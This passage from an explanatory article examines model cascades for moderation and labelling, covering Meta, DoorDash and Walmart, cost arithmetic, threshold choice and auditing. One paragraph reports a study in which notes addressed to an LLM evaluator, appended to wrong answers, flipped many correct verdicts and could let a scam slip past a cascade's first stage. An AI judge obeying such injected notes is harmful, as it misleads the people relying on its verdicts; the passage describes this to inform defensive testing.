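- A bug in the handling of masked fields stopped some rules from working, and the system silently sent the affected items to the LLM. Rule coverage, the share of requests that rules settle, seemed to have stopped growing even though engineers kept adding rules. It rose as soon as they fixed the bug.
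- An attempt to improve the classifier appeared to succeed when Meta scored it against the same model's earlier labels. Against the human labels, the gains vanished, and the classifier had in fact drifted away from the policy.
- A broad new rule raised coverage but lowered recall on a sensitive class of data. The shadow run exposed this, and the team narrowed the rule before it affected any live decision.

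The first fault was the hardest to notice because both routes return the same format, so the format did not show when the LLM had supplied a label that should have come from a rule.

In one review, Meta's staff used the stored evidence and the recorded versions of the context, rules and prompt to reconstruct why an asset had received its label. They did not run the LLM again, so the reconstruction did not depend on the LLM giving the same answer twice or on the vendor still offering it.

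How much a replay can establish depends on which route produced the label. If a rule set the label, anyone can apply the stored rule to the stored evidence and get the same result. If the LLM set it, the record shows what the LLM received, what it answered and what evidence it cited, but that evidence may not be what determined the answer. Meta does not specify which route the replayed decision took.

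All of this comes from Meta's own account. The company reports that a second internal team chose the same design over three alternatives, but it gives no overall error rate, so outsiders can copy the design without knowing how often it is wrong.

### The cost of the remaining 15%

If a rule costs 1 unit per request and the LLM costs 400, the average cost is:

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 400 = 60.85 units

The average of 60.85 units is 85% lower than if everything went to the LLM. The LLM accounts for 60 of those units, or 98.6%, so making the rules twice as fast would reduce the average by less than 1%. Raising rule coverage to 95% would reduce it to 0.95 + 20 = 20.95 units, about a third of the current average.

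Each extra percentage point of coverage saves about four units, which gives the owner a strong reason to approve broad rules. A rule that is too broad looks like a success if the owner looks only at the bill. Meta caught this problem in its own system because it tracked recall on the sensitive class as well as coverage.

### Errors that no later stage sees

Suppose the marketplace's first stage settles 8,500 of 10,000 listings and gets 1% of those 8,500 wrong, which makes 85 errors. If the LLM gets 10% of the other 1,500 wrong, it adds 150 errors, for a total of 235. Even a perfect LLM would leave the 85 first-stage errors, because it never receives those listings.

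Even with a 1% error rate, the first stage can miss a large share of the violations, because only 200 of the listings break the rules. If it can only clear listings, never block them, all 85 errors are missed violations, and the cascade's recall cannot exceed 115 / 200 = 57.5%. The marketplace can detect these misses by having people read a random sample of the cleared listings. A sample of 500 would contain about five violations.

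An early error doesn't lower a system's accuracy if the later stage would have made it too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev as a cheap first stage and GPT-6 Astra as the second to judge AI answers, for example by choosing the better of two. On the 3,744 items where Jev's top probability was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%, so passing these items on would not have improved accuracy. On the other 1,106 items, GPT-6 Astra was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%.

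A cascade works less well when something misleads its first stage without making it less confident. On pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have scored 89.1%, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

An attacker can try to produce such errors on purpose. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, took wrong answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 23.3% of correct verdicts by Jev 1.14 and 49.0% by Mercury-Decide, another decision model, but none by a third, DReX-Max. If a scammer's note fools the first-stage model and its confidence stays high, the listing never reaches the marketplace's stronger model. Testing only the stronger model against such notes would therefore miss this weakness.

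### DoorDash's SafeChat

The food-delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade to screen chat between customers and couriers for abuse. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a first version with three stages: a free moderation service that cleared about 90% of messages, a cheap LLM, and a slower, more precise LLM. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own small model.

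That model replaced the first two stages. It gives every message a safe score and an unsafe score, and passes suspicious messages to the precise LLM. The LLM rates profanity, threats and sexual content from 0 to 5. DoorDash can then match its response to the severity, for instance by giving the courier the option to cancel if a customer's message scores at least 4 in two categories.

Pereira reports that the small model handles 99.8% of messages alone, usually in under 300 milliseconds, while messages passed to the LLM can take up to three seconds. In *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk about the same system, Pereira says only that less than 10% of messages reach the LLM. The two figures are compatible, but they imply very different LLM costs. DoorDash handles over four million messages a day, so 0.2% would be about 8,000 LLM calls and 10% would be about 400,000.

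Since DoorDash launched the cascade, low- and medium-severity safety incidents have fallen by 50%. This is in one way better evidence than a test score, because it measures harm to people. However, it is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at DoorDash may have contributed. It also doesn't show whether the cascade catches more or less abuse than an LLM that reads every message. Neither account gives an error rate.

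The talk describes a real case in which the small model cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations. The LLM might have classified them correctly, but it never received them. The engineers learned of such errors mainly through complaints that reached the safety staff. They collected examples and retrained the small model, which is now in its ninth version.

DoorDash has since turned the design into a general platform called Alchemy. According to Pereira in *After It Works*, the platform uses the LLM's verdicts to train the cheap classifier. This saves labelling, but the classifier can inherit the LLM's mistakes. In live traffic, the LLM also judges only the messages that the classifier passes on. If the classifier wrongly clears an abbreviation, it gets no LLM verdict to learn from unless DoorDash also sends the LLM a sample of cleared messages.

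DoorDash has people check the platform's results on past data before a launch. In the talk, Pereira recommends labeling about 1,000 items, because reviewers who had to label more became careless.

### Walmart's annotation cascade

In *AutoRelAnnotator*, Rokon, Desai and colleagues describe a three-stage cascade that Walmart uses to rate, on a five-point scale, how well a sponsored product matches a customer's search. They trained all three stages on 1.2 million of the company's own examples. The first stage is a DeBERTa encoder, and the other two are fine-tuned LLMs with two and eight billion parameters. If none is confident enough, the system combines their ratings by vote. It has produced over 150 million annotations since 2024, which Walmart uses to train and test its search and advertising systems, not to label products while a customer waits. A batch typically takes one to three hours,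 compared with five days with human annotators.

The cascade's accuracy was 89.1%, and it cost half as much as running the eight-billion-parameter model on everything, which scored 88.9%. Most of the accuracy came from the training. GPT-4, which much stronger LLMs have since replaced, scored 68.2% without it. The last column below follows from the published shares and accuracies:

| Stage that settled the item | Share of items | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 items |
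|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa encoder | 74.5% | 91.2% | 656 |
| Two-billion-parameter LLM | 12.5% | 86.8% | 165 |
| Eight-billion-parameter LLM | 5.9% | 84.5% | 91 |
| Vote among all three | 7.1% | 79.2% | 148 |

The encoder is the most accurate of the four stages but makes about six in ten of the errors, because it classifies so many items. Even if every later stage were perfect, the cascade's accuracy could not exceed about 93.4%. An engineer who looked only at the accuracy column would start by improving the vote, but making it perfect would remove only 148 errors.

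The team refits the system's calibration every quarter on 50,000 recent samples, because outdated calibration sends items to the wrong stage and accuracy falls without warning. Even minor changes to the input format lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%.

### Choosing which items to pass on

The threshold in a cascade decides which model handles an item, so its owner has to know how often the cheap model is wrong at each level of confidence. hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade* explains a simple method. The developer has the large model label about 500 records, tries each confidence value that the small model gave as a threshold, and keeps the cheapest one that meets the target. Suppose the marketplace does this with 500 listings:

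| Threshold | Settled by the small model | Of these, different from the large model's label | Agreement over all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 4 | 99.2% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 98.0% |
| 0.80 | 450 | 25 | 95.0% |

Listings below the threshold go to the large model, so they count as agreement. With a target of 98% agreement, the marketplace would set the threshold at 0.90 and send one listing in five to the large model.

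That choice leaves no margin for luck in the sample. Li and colleagues instead require that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stay within the limit, which they set at two percentage points:

d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

For each of the n labelled items, d is −1 if only the stronger model is right, 1 if only the cascade is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of d is d̄ and its standard deviation is s. If the small model was wrong in every disagreement in the table, the threshold of 0.90 gives −0.020 − 0.010 = −0.030 and fails. The threshold of 0.95 gives −0.008 − 0.007 = −0.015 and passes, but the marketplace then has to send two in five listings to the stronger model.

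The stricter rule makes a large difference with small samples. In simulations with about 100 labelled items, thresholds chosen by the average alone lost more than two points about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for thresholds chosen by the stricter rule.

Li and colleagues' rule needs labels that show which model was right. The simpler method, as noted on hamel.dev, measures only agreement with the large model, so it counts the large model's mistakes as correct.

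*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) introduces BARGAIN, a method that gives a statistical guarantee of agreement. It starts with the strictest threshold and has the large model label items until a test confirms that the threshold meets the target. It then moves to the next lower threshold, and stops when further labelling no longer seems worthwhile. The user sets the acceptable risk of failure, such as 10%. An older method that was supposed to respect the same limit missed its target more than 75% of the time on data altered to mislead it.

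Guaranteeing a level of agreement doesn't ensure that a system will avoid many calls to the large model. With a target of 90% agreement, the version of BARGAIN that sets a separate threshold for each label avoided 58.6% of these calls on court opinions, but only 11.1% on film scripts.

Rare categories are harder still. In one of the test sets, about one item in 1,000 was positive, as rare as gift-card requests are at the marketplace. When Zeighami and colleagues required a guaranteed recall of 90% with 400 labels, the version with the full guarantee had a precision of 0.1%, so it flagged nearly everything. They proved that methods of this type cannot avoid low precision in such cases if the guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset. Relaxing the guarantee raised precision to 97.8%, but the relaxed version may miss positive items scattered thinly among low scores.

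A threshold chosen for one kind of item may also fail on another. Li and colleagues used a mixed sample to choose a threshold for passing items from Jev to GPT-5.6 Sol. The cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on questions that needed expert knowledge or reasoning. It was 0.8 points more accurate on ordinary comparisons, but that difference could be due to chance. When they set new thresholds for two difficult sets of questions, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to pass on 74% of the items and saved only a quarter of the cost.

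Subramanian found a similar contrast in a cascade with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second stage. On a test of whether answers follow instructions, the cascade matched Opus alone by sending it 17% of items. On harder questions about correctness, the cascade scored 92.3% even when it sent 60% of items to Opus, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

### What an auditor has to follow

In a system like Meta's, an auditor can check most decisions by reading a rule, which would be impossible if an LLM made all of them. But the auditor first has to know which stage made each decision. For each item, the record must therefore include the stage that made the decision, the score from every earlier stage and the thresholds in force at the time.

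The auditor also has to test each route separately. If rules decide 85% of items and the LLM decides the rest, a random sample of 500 decisions would include about 75 made by the LLM. If seven of those were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the LLM's error rate would run from about 5% to 18%. If the small model decides 99.8% of items, as DoorDash reported, a sample of the same size would include about one LLM decision.

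Combined systems also go through many configurations. If the marketplace changes its rules every week, its prompt every month and its LLM twice a year, it makes 66 changes a year and may run 67 different configurations. Two sellers who posted the same text a month apart may have been judged under different rules, a different prompt and a different model. The marketplace can replay both decisions only if it kept every version and recorded which ones were active together.

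A readable rule can depend on the output of a model that an auditor cannot interpret. One of Meta's examples of a combined rule tests whether a field's semantic type is "ACCOUNT_ID", and Meta lists the output of machine-learning scanners among its evidence. If such a scanner assigned the type, an auditor can follow the rule and still not know why its condition was true.

Backup models also add to the work of auditing. When DoorDash's own servers fail, an outside vendor's slower model temporarily takes over the first stage, so the same message could get a different verdict during an outage. An auditor who reran that message on the usual model would not be testing the model that produced the verdict.

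Some newer cascades change the question as well as the model. Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing*, give the example of a lawyer who wants to know which Supreme Court opinions overturn a lower court's decision. A cheap model first reads an excerpt and answers an easier question, such as whether the excerpt mentions a lower court. If the model confidently answers no, the system records that the opinion overturns nothing. An LLM writes these easier questions, and a small trained classifier chooses the excerpts.

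At a target of 90% agreement with the large model, these cascades cut the cost of running the models by a further 48.5% on average, compared with cascades that change only the model. But they are much harder to audit. If the system wrongly excludes an opinion, the lawyer's own question may never have reached any model. To find the error, an auditor has to recover the question the LLM wrote, the excerpt the classifier selected and the threshold for that stage. The auditor then has to check whether the missing mention of a lower court was in the text the classifier left out.
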